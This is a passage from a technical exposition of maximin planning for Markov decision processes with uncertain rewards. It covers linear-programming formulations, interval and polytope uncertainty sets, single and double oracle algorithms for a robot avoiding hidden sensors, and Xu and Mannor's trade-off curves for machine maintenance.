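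$$3\min\!\big(\tfrac{x}{2},\,1-\tfrac{x}{2}\big)=\min(1.5x,\ 3-1.5x).$$

The two expressions are the returns at $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,3)$, the two ends of the cut edge. They are equal at $x=1$, where the guarantee is 1.5. An agent reaches that frequency by staying with probability 2/3 at each visit to A.

For the adversary's side, recall that the best return under a known reward is $\max(2a,b)$. Since $2a+b$ is at least 3, the larger of $2a$ and $b$ is at least 1.5, and it equals 1.5 only at $a=0.75$, $b=1.5$. Under this reward the return is

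$$0.75x+1.5\left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)=1.5$$

for every $x$.

Every policy is therefore optimal for the adversary's reward, including the policy that always stays and the one that goes at once, each of which guarantees 0. As in the one-state problem, optimising for that reward is not enough, so the planner has to take $\mu$ from the joint program.

As *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* describes, the rewards for which a given policy is optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so deterministic policies divide $R$ into regions. Here, staying is optimal where $b\le 2a$ and going is optimal where $b\ge 2a$, and the two tie because the adversary's reward lies on the border. Whenever the maximin frequencies are a mixture of several deterministic policies, each of those policies is optimal for the adversary's reward, because the mixture is a best reply to that reward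 and its return is the average of theirs.

The multiplier of 1/2 means that replacing the 3 in $2a+b\ge 3$ with 4 would raise the guarantee from 1.5 to 2. Small changes to the upper limits on $a$ and $b$ would have no effect, but a large cut to the limit on $a$ can raise the guarantee, even though it lowers the most that staying can be worth. For example, if the limit on $a$ drops from 2 to 0.5, then $b$ must be at least 2, so going at once guarantees 2.

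A small change in the upper limit on $a$ can also change the policy abruptly. The agent stays with probability 2/3 when the limit is just above 0.75 and never stays when it is just below, although the guarantee hardly changes. Xu and Mannor object to worst-case planning partly because the quality of the solution depends heavily on how the set is modeled, and people often choose the set by an ad hoc rule. A planner who isn't sure whether the limit should be 0.7 or 0.8 has this problem.

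### Independent intervals

The simplest way to describe uncertainty is to give each reward its own interval, $\ell(s,a)\le r(s,a)\le u(s,a)$, and let them vary independently. Since frequencies are never negative, lowering a reward never raises a policy's return. The reward $\ell$, with every entry at its lower bound, is therefore a worst case for all policies at once, and

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{\ell\le r\le u}\ \mu\cdot r\;=\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mu\cdot\ell .$$

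The maximin policy is an optimal policy for $\ell$. An ordinary MDP solver can find it, and the planner never needs to randomise. The upper bounds have no effect. If the problem uses costs instead of rewards, the planner uses the highest cost of every pair, and the lower bounds have no effect.

In the two-state example without the condition $2a+b\ge 3$, both lower bounds are 0, so every policy has a security level of 0 and is maximin. Raising the upper limit on $b$ from 4 to 4,000 would make going at once much more attractive to most people, but the criterion would still rank it equal to staying.

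Adding the condition back raises the best guarantee from 0 to 1.5. The ranges stay the same, with $a$ between 0 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 4, so the whole gain comes from ruling out some combinations of $a$ and $b$. Keeping only the range of each reward would replace $R$ with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, and the best guarantee would fall back to 0.

Upper bounds can be ignored only if the intervals apply to the rewards themselves. If the intervals instead apply to parameters that several rewards share, both bounds can matter, as they did for the number $t$ in the earlier example with two starting states.

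### Removing the bounds

What happens if the user takes back the ranges for $a$ and $b$ and keeps only $2a+b\ge 3$? The adversary can now move along the line $2a+b=3$ as far as it likes. With $b=3-2a$, the return is

$$ax+(3-2a)\left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)=3-1.5x+2a(x-1).$$

If $x>1$, the adversary can lower the return without limit by sending $a$ to minus infinity. If $x<1$, it can do the same by sending $a$ to plus infinity. When $x=1$, $a$ cancels and the return is 1.5.

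The general condition is already in the joint program. When $R$ is non-empty, a policy has a finite worst case exactly if its frequencies satisfy

$$\mu=C^{\top}y\quad\text{for some } y\ge 0,$$

that is, if $\mu$ is a non-negative combination of the rows of $C$. If it is, $d\cdot y$ is a lower bound on the return. If it isn't, Farkas's lemma gives a direction $z$ with $Cz\ge 0$ and $\mu\cdot z<0$, and the adversary can move along $z$ for ever without leaving $R$. For the set with the single inequality $2a+b\ge 3$, the frequencies $x$ and $1-x/2$ must be in the ratio 2 to 1, which again gives $x=1$.

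The joint program therefore also works for unbounded sets, since $C^{\top}y=\mu$ excludes every policy whose return could fall without limit. If this excludes every policy, the program is infeasible and no policy has a guaranteed minimum return. For a non-empty bounded set, the only direction with $Cz\ge 0$ is $z=0$, so no policy is excluded. Lower bounds on all the rewards also ensure this, even without upper bounds, because every non-negative $\mu$ is then a non-negative combination of the rows of $C$.

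In the example, the best policy and its guarantee are the same with or without the ranges. But for a policy that is slightly off, at $x=1.1$, the security level is 1.35 with the ranges and minus infinity without them. An agent that can only approximate the right probability therefore needs the ranges, even though their multipliers are zero.

### Offset and scale

Grand-Clément notes that multiplying a single known reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The maximin policies for a reward set are also unchanged if every member gets the same factor and constant. Adding $k$ to every entry of every member raises all returns by $k/(1-\gamma)$, since the frequencies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

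Changing one member alone is different. Suppose $R$ contains only the rewards $(a,b)=(1.5,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The returns are $1.5x$ and $3-1.5x$, and the agent stays with probability 2/3, as before. Now add 1 to every entry of the second reward, including the entry for going. The best policy under the second reward is still to go at once, but each return under it is 2 higher. The planner equates $1.5x$ with $5-1.5x$, which gives $x=5/3$ and a staying probability of

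$$\frac{5/3}{1+5/6}=\frac{10}{11}.$$

Doubling the second reward instead gives $1.5x=6-3x$, so $x=4/3$ and the agent stays with probability 4/5.

Both changes raise the policy's return under the second reward, so the planner guards more against the first by staying more often. If the added constant is 1.5 or more, the first reward is the worst case for every policy, and the planner always stays, as it would if the second reward weren't in the set. Multiplying the second reward by a factor $k$ gives a staying probability of $2k/(1+2k)$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows but never reaches it, because always staying earns 0 under the second reward at any scale.

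An offset can be hard to spot because it need not add the same amount to every reward. For any numbers $\varphi(s)$, adding $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)$ to each reward $r(s,a)$ changes every policy's return by the same amount, $-\sum_s p_0(s)\varphi(s)$. This follows from the flow constraints. In the example, $\varphi(A)=-2$ and $\varphi(B)=0$ add 1 to the reward for staying, 2 to the reward for going, and nothing at B. This raises every return by 2, as adding 1 to every reward does, so either change to the second reward gives 10/11.

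The rewards in a set therefore need a common zero and a common unit. If the planner knows only which policy is best under each reward, neither is determined, and the maximin policy will depend on arbitrary choices. Minimax regret still depends on the scale of each reward but not on its offset, because adding a constant changes a policy's return and the best attainable return by the same amount.

### Two guarantees

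The first guarantee mentioned earlier for maximin policies applies to any policy. If the true reward $r^{\circ}$ is in $R$, the policy's expected return is at least its security level, because the security level is the policy's lowest expected return over all rewards in $R$.

This holds for all policies simultaneously, so the planner can choose its policy after seeing $R$. If it builds $R$ from data with a method that captures the true reward 95% of the time, at least 95% of the time the policy it picks will earn at least its security level in expectation. The planner doesn't need to correct for having searched over policies.

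If the true reward $r^{\circ}$ lies outside $R$, but some member of $R$ differs from it by at most $\eta$ in every entry, the maximin policy's return is at least the security level minus $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For instance, if the true reward in the two-state example is $a=0.5$, $b=1$, then $2a+b$ is only 2. Raising both numbers by 1/3 brings the pair into $R$, so the policy's return is at least $1.5-2/3$, about 0.83, and its actual return is 1.

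The second guarantee limits what the planner gives up if its best estimate was right after all. Let the nominal reward $\hat r$ be in $R$, and let every member of $R$ be within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat r$ in every entry. Write $\hat\mu$ for the frequencies of an optimal policy under $\hat r$ and $\mu^*$ for those of a maximin policy. Then

$$\mu^*\cdot\hat r\ \ge\ \min_{r\in R}\mu^*\cdot r\ \ge\ \min_{r\in R}\hat\mu\cdot r\ \ge\ \hat\mu\cdot\hat r-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

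The first step holds because $\hat r$ is in $R$, and the second because $\mu^*$ has the highest security level. The third holds because lowering each reward by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the return by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the frequencies. Under the nominal reward, a maximin policy therefore loses at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the optimum. The proof only uses how far rewards can fall below $\hat r$, so $\varepsilon$ need not bound how far they can rise above it.

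No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions. The first action has a nominal reward of $\varepsilon$ that could be as low as 0, and the second certainly earns a tiny positive reward. The maximin planner always chooses the second action and loses almost $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the nominal reward is correct.

The loss is often well below the bound. In the two-state example with the original constraints, let the nominal reward be $a=1.5$, $b=1$. Under this reward, always staying earns 3 and the maximin policy earns 2, so the loss is 1. Neither reward can be more than 1.5 below its nominal value, which makes the bound 3.

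The bound gives little reason to prefer maximin planning, because a similar one holds for the nominal policy, which is optimal for the estimate $\hat r$. If the true reward is within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat r$ in every entry, the nominal policy earns at least $\hat\mu\cdot\hat r-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ under it. The chain of inequalities above gives the maximin policy the same lower bound. No policy has a higher security level than the maximin policy, but how much higher that level is than the nominal policy's depends on the shape of $R$. The two levels are equal if every reward can fall by the same $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, because the worst case then subtracts the same amount from every policy's return.

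## A robot avoiding hidden sensors

In 2003 McMahan and colleagues studied a maximin problem with a real adversary. A robot has to cross Rangos Hall at Carnegie Mellon University, which was set up for laser tag with overturned tables and boxes. An opponent hides a sensor in the hall. The robot has a map but can't detect the sensor, and it has to reach one of three goals while spending as little time as possible in the sensor's view.

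### One cost vector for each placement

The robot knows what a sensor would see from any position. In the published example, the opponent can choose among four locations and eight directions, so there are 32 placements. Each placement determines the cost of every move in every cell of the map, and these costs form a vector $c_j$. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the maximin policy minimizes the highest expected cost over these placements.

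The penalty for each move is the distance travelled, between 1 and $\sqrt5$ cell widths. Being in a sensor's view adds 10 at the limit of its range, rising to 20 right next to it. The robot will therefore take a detour of almost 20 cells to avoid one step directly in front of a sensor.

There is no discounting, because the run ends at a goal. The frequency $\mu(s,a)$ is now the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in cell $s$, and the flow constraints hold with $\gamma=1$. These constraints no longer bound the frequencies, since a robot could circle forever, but every move carries a penalty, so no optimal policy does this.

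We can picture the problem as a table with a row for each deterministic policy and a column for each placement. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the expected cost $\mu_i\cdot c_j$, which the robot wants to be low and the opponent wants to be high. This is a zero-sum matrix game, and the smallest grid in the experiments, with 2,430 cells and 16 compass directions, gives it up to $16^{2430}$ rows. Nobody can write out such a table, but a lottery over rows has the same frequencies as a single randomised policy, so the planner can optimise over $\mu$ instead:

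$$\min_{\mu,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu\cdot c_j\le z\ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,k,\quad \mu\ge0\ \text{ and the flow constraints.}$$

Apart from the signs, this is the program given earlier for a short list of candidate rewards. Its dual finds the opponent's best lottery $q$ over placements:

$$\max_{v,\,q}\ v(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le\sum_j q_j\,c_j(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),\quad \sum_j q_j=1,\quad q\ge0 .$$

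Here $s_0$ is the robot's starting cell, and $v(s)$ is the lowest expected cost of getting from $s$ to a goal when the opponent draws a placement from $q$.

### The published solution

The robot's optimal policy is a random mixture of paths to the three goals. The opponent chooses among four sensor placements with probabilities 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28, leaving a total of about 0.01 for the others.

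These weights are the multipliers on the constraints $\mu\cdot c_j\le z$, not estimates of where the sensor is. The robot's expected cost is therefore exactly $z$ under each of the four placements and no higher under the rest. Adding a small amount to the cost of every trip under the second placement would raise the lowest guaranteed cost by 0.42 times that amount. Every path in the robot's mixture is a minimum-cost path for the cost vectors averaged with these weights, but if the robot always took the same path, the opponent could place the sensor to watch it.

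The opponent can also draw a new placement from $q$ at every step without changing the expected cost, as long as the draws don't depend on where the robot is. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a guard who has many cameras but only one monitor, and must choose which camera to watch at each moment. In another of their examples, three judges mark a welding robot for speed, power consumption and precision, and any of them can eliminate it. The same program finds the policy with the highest minimum score, even though this problem has no sensors or opponent.

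### Adding one path at a time

A general solver makes no use of the fact that the robot's problem is easy once $q$ is known. The planner can then average the cost vectors and find the cheapest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method, or with value iteration if moves have random outcomes. A procedure that returns one player's best choice when the other's is fixed is a best-response oracle. The *Single Oracle* algorithm of McMahan and colleagues uses one for the robot:

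1. Start with any lottery $q$ over the placements and an empty list of paths.
2. Find the cheapest path for the cost vectors averaged with $q$. If it is already on the list, stop; otherwise add it.
3. Solve the small game in which the robot can use only the listed paths and the opponent can use every placement. Take the opponent's lottery as the new $q$ and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is a linear program with one constraint for each listed path:

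$$\max_{q,\,\theta}\ \theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\le\sum_j q_j\,(\mu_i\cdot c_j)\ \text{ for every listed path } i,\quad \sum_j q_j=1,\quad q\ge0 .$$

Its value is an upper bound on the value of the full game, because a robot with fewer paths to choose from can't do better. The cost of the path found in step 2 is a lower bound, because the opponent can guarantee at least that cost by committing to $q$. A planner can stop once the bounds are close enough and use the mixture of listed paths given by the program's multipliers. The upper bound is that mixture's highest expected cost.

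Suppose there are two placements and four routes. Route A costs 2 under the first placement and 8 under the second. Route B costs 8 and 2, route C costs 5 and 3, and route D, a long detour, costs 9 under both. The opponent starts with all its weight on the first placement.

| Round | Weight on first placement | Cheapest route | Lower bound | Upper bound after adding the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
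| 1 | 1 | A | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | B | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | C | 4 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 5/8 | A or C (tie) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The robot takes A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4, for an expected cost of 4.25 under either placement. Route B is added to the list but isn't used in the solution, and D is never added.

The algorithm must stop because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round adds a new one. When it stops, the lowest-cost path against $q$ is already on the list. The constraint for that path requires its cost against $q$ to be at least $\theta$, so the lower bound has reached the upper bound and both equal the value of the game.

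This approach applies Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method for splitting up large linear programs. The robot's lowest cost against $q$ is a concave function of $q$, and each path gives a linear function that never lies below it. The small program maximises the minimum of the linear functions found so far, and the oracle adds a new one where that minimum exceeds the robot's true lowest cost.

### Two sensors among 100 sites

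The Single Oracle algorithm still needs every cost vector. That is fine for 32 placements, but an opponent who can put two sensors at any of 100 sites has 4,950 possible placements. On the finest grid in the experiments, each cost vector has 972,704 entries, and 32 of them took up about 236 megabytes. At that rate, all 4,950 would need about 36 gigabytes, and the machine had half a gigabyte. The direct program would need the same data.

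In this model, a cell in view of both sensors costs no more than a cell in view of one, so the cost of a pair depends on how the two fields of view overlap. If the costs of the two sensors were added instead, 100 vectors would be enough. The planner could then give each site a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 2, and use the general program for polytopes.

The *Double Oracle* algorithm uses a second oracle, which finds the most damaging placement for a given mixture of paths. Both players now have a list, which starts with one arbitrary entry. Each round has three steps:

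1. Solve the small game in which both players can use only their lists. This gives a mixture of paths $p$ and a lottery over placements $q$.
2. Find the robot's cheapest path against $q$, among all paths, and add it to the robot's list. Its cost is a lower bound on the value of the full game.
3. Find the opponent's most damaging placement against $p$, among all placements, and add it to the opponent's list. The cost it inflicts is an upper bound.

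The value of the small game is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the value of the full game, because both players are restricted. The algorithm stops when the two bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance, or when neither oracle returns anything new. In the second case, the lowest-cost path against $q$ is already in the small game, so its cost equals the small game's value. The same holds for the most damaging placement against $p$. The bounds therefore coincide, and $p$ and $q$ form a saddle point of the full game. The algorithm must eventually stop, because in the worst case the lists grow until they contain every path and every placement.

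The second oracle can simply check every placement, as it did in the experiments. For pairs of sensors, the cost of being seen by both is at most the sum of the costs of being seen by each, so a faster oracle could skip every pair whose sum is below the cost of the best pair found so far.

### Running times

McMahan and colleagues compared the algorithms on the map of Rangos Hall, using cells 10 to 50 cm wide. They ran each method five times on a 1 GHz Pentium III with 512 MB of memory and averaged the times. For the direct method, they gave the opponent's program to CPLEX, a commercial solver.

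| Grid | Placements | Direct program (s) | Double Oracle (s) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 | 15 |

The largest ratio, 8,713 seconds for CPLEX against 18.3 for the Double Oracle algorithm, exaggerates the algorithm's advantage. CPLEX ran short of memory on the three middle-sized problems, which partly explains its times there. On the two smallest problems, which give a fairer comparison, the Double Oracle algorithm was about 30 and 12 times faster, though its times leave out the overhead of calling CPLEX from Java. The tests used 2003 hardware and solvers, and a current solver would probably handle the smaller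 programs easily, but the algorithm's lower memory use should remain an advantage for longer.

The Double Oracle algorithm also beat the Single Oracle algorithm on all seven problems, most clearly when there were many placements. With 328 placements it finished in 47 rounds, so its small game never contained more than 48 placements. Path planning took at least 90% of the running time, so a faster planner would speed up the whole method almost in proportion. In his thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, McMahan (2006) also concluded that the direct program solves these problems in polynomial time but is too slow at realistic sizes, and that the oracle methods are more than ten times faster.

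### If the robot could see its costs

All of this assumes that the robot can't tell when a sensor sees it. In the four-route example, a robot that learned where the sensors were before choosing a route would take A or B and incur a loss of 2 instead of 4.25. A real robot would incur some loss to get this information, for instance by looking into a corridor and retreating if a sensor saw it.

No single $\mu$ describes a policy that reacts to the rewards or costs it observes. To find one, the planner would need a partially observable MDP, in which the true cost vector is a hidden part of the state and the costs observed so far are clues to it. Such problems are hard to solve in general. The policy from the linear program would keep its guarantee, but better ones might exist.

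Grand-Clément's result for convex sets doesn't apply here, because the opponent can randomise over placements but can't install the average of two sensors. It is reasonable to assume that the costs are hidden if the robot can't detect the sensors, or if it has already lost by the time it notices one.

### How many rounds the method can need

The convergence proof gives no useful limit on the number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that some games need an enormous number. In one such game, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick $n-1$. But the best reply to any mixture of numbers up to $m$ is at most $m+1$, so the highest number on the lists rises by at most one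 per round.

If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, a game with $2^k$ numbers needs only a number of states proportional to $k$. With $k=20$ there are about a million numbers, and if both players start in the lower half, the algorithm needs more than 500,000 rounds. Tie-breaking doesn't affect this result, because there are no ties. In a similar game where both players observe the state, the proof assumes the least favourable choice among equally good replies.

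Zhang and Sandholm also report that in practice the method tends to need only tens or hundreds of rounds, even for very large games. Some variants that use the tree structure of a game have polynomial limits. For a sensor problem with a short list of cost vectors, the direct linear program is a polynomial-time alternative.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no rule for choosing the mixture in the small game can avoid the bad cases if it uses only that game's payoffs. For every such rule there is a game in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or first has to add every strategy, even if some equilibrium uses just one. A rule that used the whole payoff table would need only a few rounds on the same game, but nobody has that table for large games. Their own method generates several candidate strategies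 and keeps the one that leaves an unrestricted opponent the least to gain. In their experiments it came close to equilibrium in fewer rounds than earlier methods.

Other researchers do not solve the small game exactly. The Online Double Oracle algorithm shifts weight towards better strategies in each round, and after $T$ rounds the remaining gap is at most of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the length of the longer list at the end. Whenever it adds a strategy, it resets all the weights on that player's list to be equal. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. This takes a single calculation because costs are linear. For example, a path's total cost over all past rounds is the number of rounds times its cost under the average cost vector.

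Wang and colleagues improve the rate to $\sqrt{k/T}$, but only for the gap measured against strategies already on the lists, and only if new strategies don't take too much of the weight when they are added. They support the second condition with measurements but don't prove that it always holds. Neither rate rules out the slow cases above, because $k$ can be exponentially large.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that implementations often stop once the small game's value hardly changes between rounds. This rule can stop the algorithm far from the equilibrium. In the number game, if both players start at 0, their lists stay identical and the small game's value is 0 in every round, so the algorithm would stop almost at once. The gap between the bounds would show that the equilibrium is still far off, but the gap is only reliable if the oracles are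 exact. The capture-the-flag algorithm approximates one of its oracles, so the paper claims only an approximate, empirical equilibrium.

### Larger routing problems

In *The Price of Covertness*, Hu, Jin and Yang (2026) use the single-oracle method to plan routes for a vehicle crossing an uncertain current while a defender secretly chooses where to put its sensing capacity. With four possible sites, seven calls to the route planner brought the bounds to within 0.4% of the game's value, and the vehicle randomized among four of the seven routes.

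They also prove that an optimal mixture never needs more routes than there are sites. With $k$ sites, each route has a list of $k$ costs. All the routes in an optimal mixture have the same expected cost against the defender's lottery, so their lists lie in a space of dimension at most $k-1$. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in such a space is also an average of at most $k$ of them. By the same argument, the robot in Rangos Hall needs at most 32 paths.

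*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) is closest to the original problem, but uses road maps instead of the hall. A vehicle picks a route, and an opponent attacks any set of roads that fits its budget. The number of possible attacks is exponential in the number of roads, and finding the best one is a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit). This makes the game NP-hard, so the polynomial-time guarantee for a listed set of cost vectors does not help.

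The Double Oracle algorithm still worked well in tests where it stopped at a gap of 0.1. On a map of part of eastern Ukraine with 5,730 nodes, it took 1.2 to 2.7 seconds and 19 to 49 rounds, depending on the budget. On a Californian map with 56,410 nodes and the highest budget, it took 84 seconds and 140 rounds.

Černý and colleagues also estimated the chance that a vehicle gets through, although their game minimises expected penalties rather than the risk of being stopped. On a smaller Californian map, with the opponent's budget at its highest, the fastest route had a 3% chance against an opponent who knew it, while the randomised plan had a 70% chance. Most plans for this map also held up fairly well when the opponent was stronger than expected. Plans made for a budget of 2 or 3 still had a 72% chance against a budget of 6. The exception was the plan made for a budget of 1, which had a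 35% chance against a budget of 5, compared with 73% for a plan that assumed the right budget. The guarantee doesn't cover stronger opponents, because they can choose cost vectors that the planner left out of the set.

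## Machine maintenance with uncertain running costs

If the best estimate of the reward is correct, a maximin policy can earn less than a policy optimized for that estimate. In 2006 Xu and Mannor showed how to compute this loss exactly, along with every efficient tradeoff between nominal and worst-case return.

The method was tested on a machine that its owner has to keep going for $T$ periods. The machine's condition $h$ runs from 1 (new) to $n$ (worn out). In each period the owner can replace the machine at a known cost, which brings the condition back to 1, or keep it running. A running machine moves from $h$ to $h+1$ with a known probability, and the owner must replace a machine in condition $n$.

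Only the running costs are uncertain. The nominal cost in condition $h$ is $\sqrt{h-1}$ and the true cost lies within $2h/n$ of it, so the owner knows least about old machines. An owner who trusts the estimates plans with running costs of $\sqrt{h-1}$. The intervals are independent, so a maximin owner plans with their upper limits, $\sqrt{h-1}+2h/n$. The two ends of the published trade-off curve give their approximate total costs:

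| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the nominal costs | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Maximin | 18.76 | 25.68 |

The maximin policy costs 1.97 more if the estimates are right and 3.60 less in the worst case, a difference of about 12% either way. If the owner thought that the running costs were either all nominal or all at their upper limits, the maximin policy would be the better of the two when the probability of the upper limits was above 35%.

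For any policy, the gap between the two costs is the expected sum of the half-widths $2h/n$ over the periods in which the machine runs. This gap is 12.49 for the nominal policy and 6.92 for the maximin policy, which runs worn machines less. Xu and Mannor don't report the number of periods, the number of conditions, the rate of wear or the replacement cost they used, so it is hard to tell how well these figures would apply to other machines.

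### Weighing the estimate against the worst case

To find the policies in between, Xu and Mannor maximise a weighted sum of the two aims:

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \ \lambda\,\mu\cdot\hat r+(1-\lambda)\min_{r\in R}\mu\cdot r ,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1 .$$

The weighted sum depends only on the nominal return at $\lambda=1$ and only on the security level at $\lambda=0$. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy does at least as well on both measures and better on one. For any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, every policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto efficient, because improving one measure without reducing the other would raise the sum. At $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=1$, the planner has to break ties in favour of the other measure to ensure efficiency.

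Every Pareto-efficient policy is also optimal for some weight $\lambda$. If we average the frequencies of two policies, the nominal return is the average of theirs, and the security level is at least the average of theirs, because the two policies may have different worst rewards. The region on and below the curve of best attainable pairs is therefore convex. We can draw a straight line through any efficient point with the whole region on one side, and its slope gives a $\lambda$ for which the point is optimal.

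The weighted problem is itself a maximin problem. Since $\lambda\,\mu\cdot\hat r+(1-\lambda)\,\mu\cdot r$ is the return under the reward $\lambda\hat r+(1-\lambda)r$, the planner is maximising its guarantee over a copy of $R$ that has shrunk towards $\hat r$. For the machine, this amounts to planning with running costs of

$$\sqrt{h-1}+(1-\lambda)\frac{2h}{n}.$$

$\lambda$ sets a surcharge that rises with wear, and for each $\lambda$ the owner solves an ordinary MDP with known costs. Deterministic policies achieve the corners of the trade-off curve, and the owner needs to randomise only to reach a point between two corners.

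### Tracing the whole curve in one pass

When $R$ is the polytope $Cr\ge d$, the earlier joint program needs only a new objective:

$$\max_{\mu,\,y}\ \ \lambda\,\hat r\cdot\mu+(1-\lambda)\,d\cdot y .$$

The constraints don't contain $\lambda$, so the feasible region stays the same as the weight changes. Some corner of it is optimal for each $\lambda$, and it stays optimal over an interval of values before a neighbouring corner takes over. Parametric linear programming follows these changes with a variant of the simplex method:

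1. Solve the program for $\lambda=0$, breaking ties in favour of the nominal return.
2. For each variable that is now zero, calculate how fast the nominal return would rise ($g$) and how fast the guarantee would fall ($l$) if the variable increased.
3. Among the variables with a positive $g$, bring in the one with the highest ratio $g/l$ and move to the new corner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no variable can raise the nominal return.

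A move is worthwhile when $\lambda g>(1-\lambda)l$, or equivalently $\lambda>l/(g+l)$, so the variable with the highest ratio $g/l$ is the first to become worthwhile as $\lambda$ rises from 0. The corners determine the whole curve, because the efficient pairs between two successive corners lie on the straight line joining them. In theory the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Xu and Mannor note that the method works well in practice, as other simplex methods do.

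Backward induction over a fixed number of periods, as in the machine's case, gives each state a value that is piecewise linear in $\lambda$. On each interval where the values for later periods are linear, parametric linear programming solves the state's small linear program for every $\lambda$, starting from the solution at the end of the previous interval.

The owner can then choose a policy from the curve without fixing $\lambda$ in advance. The method requires known transition probabilities. *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance* (Shahri Majarshin, Marandi and colleagues, 2025) treats the machine's degradation as uncertain, and in such problems the best compromise can depend on past states as well as the present one.

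### The curve for the two-state example

Take the two-state example with the condition $2a+b\ge3$, the ranges 0 to 2 for $a$ and 0 to 4 for $b$, and a nominal reward of $a=1$, $b=4$. An agent that stays with frequency $x$ has a nominal return of

$$x+4\left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)=4-x$$

and a security level of $\min(1.5x,\,3-1.5x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the nominal return falls from 4 to 3 and the guarantee rises from 0 to 1.5. Beyond $x=1$ both fall, so no efficient policy stays more often than that. The maximin policy loses 1 if the nominal reward is correct.

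For $x$ between 0 and 1 the weighted sum is

$$\lambda(4-x)+(1-\lambda)\,1.5x=4\lambda+(1.5-2.5\lambda)\,x .$$

The coefficient of $x$ is zero at $\lambda=0.6$. Below that value the agent chooses the maximin policy, and above it the agent goes to B at once. The shrunken reward set gives the same threshold, because at $\lambda=0.6$ the worst reward $(1.5,0)$ becomes $(1.2,2.4)$, which makes staying and going equally good.

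Because the curve is a straight line, an intermediate policy is optimal only at exactly 0.6, where the policies tie. A planner who wants an intermediate policy can set a minimum guarantee and maximise the nominal return subject to it. With a minimum of 0.75, the solution is $x=0.5$, which means the agent stays with probability 0.4 at each visit to A and has a nominal return of 3.5.

### A simulation with uniform costs

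Xu and Mannor also tested each of their maintenance policies on 300 random draws of the running costs, with a uniform distribution over the intervals. They divided each resulting cost by the lowest nominal cost and summarised a policy's 300 results $s_1,\dots,s_{300}$ by

$$v(\alpha)=\Big(\frac1{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}s_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is the mean when $\alpha=1$. Higher values of $\alpha$ put more weight on expensive draws, and at $\alpha=1000$ the result is within 0.6% of the largest of the 300 costs. Policies with $\lambda$ near 1 did well for small $\alpha$ and worse for large $\alpha$.

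The result for $\alpha=1$ follows from the design, because each interval is centred on the nominal cost. A policy's average cost over many draws is therefore its nominal cost, and caution can't lower that average. The results for large $\alpha$ are more informative, because they show that a risk-averse owner can benefit from some caution even if nominal costs are correct on average.

The simulation is much milder than the worst case, though. In the same units, the maximin policy can cost up to 1.53 and the nominal policy up to 1.74, but the vertical axis of the published plot ends at 1.4. When the errors are independent, a high cost in one condition tends to offset a low cost in another. If an owner derived all the estimates from the same faulty records, the estimates might all be too low, and the maximin policy would help most in that case. The simulation doesn't include errors of this kind.

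### The objection that maximin is too conservative

Xu and Mannor object that a worst-case policy may do only moderately well under every reward in the set. It also doesn't favor the nominal reward, which may be close to the truth. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mention a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

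These examples are persuasive because we know that red floors are rarely lava. A planner without such knowledge has no grounds for treating the worst case as too unlikely to matter. Xu and Mannor consider it an advantage that their method makes no assumptions about probabilities, but the owner still has to choose a point on the curve. If the planner has a probability distribution over rewards, it can use that to decide how much of the bad tail to guard against.

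A planner may also know something in between. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses a sequence of nested sets, each with its own probability of containing the true parameters.

### Percentile optimisation

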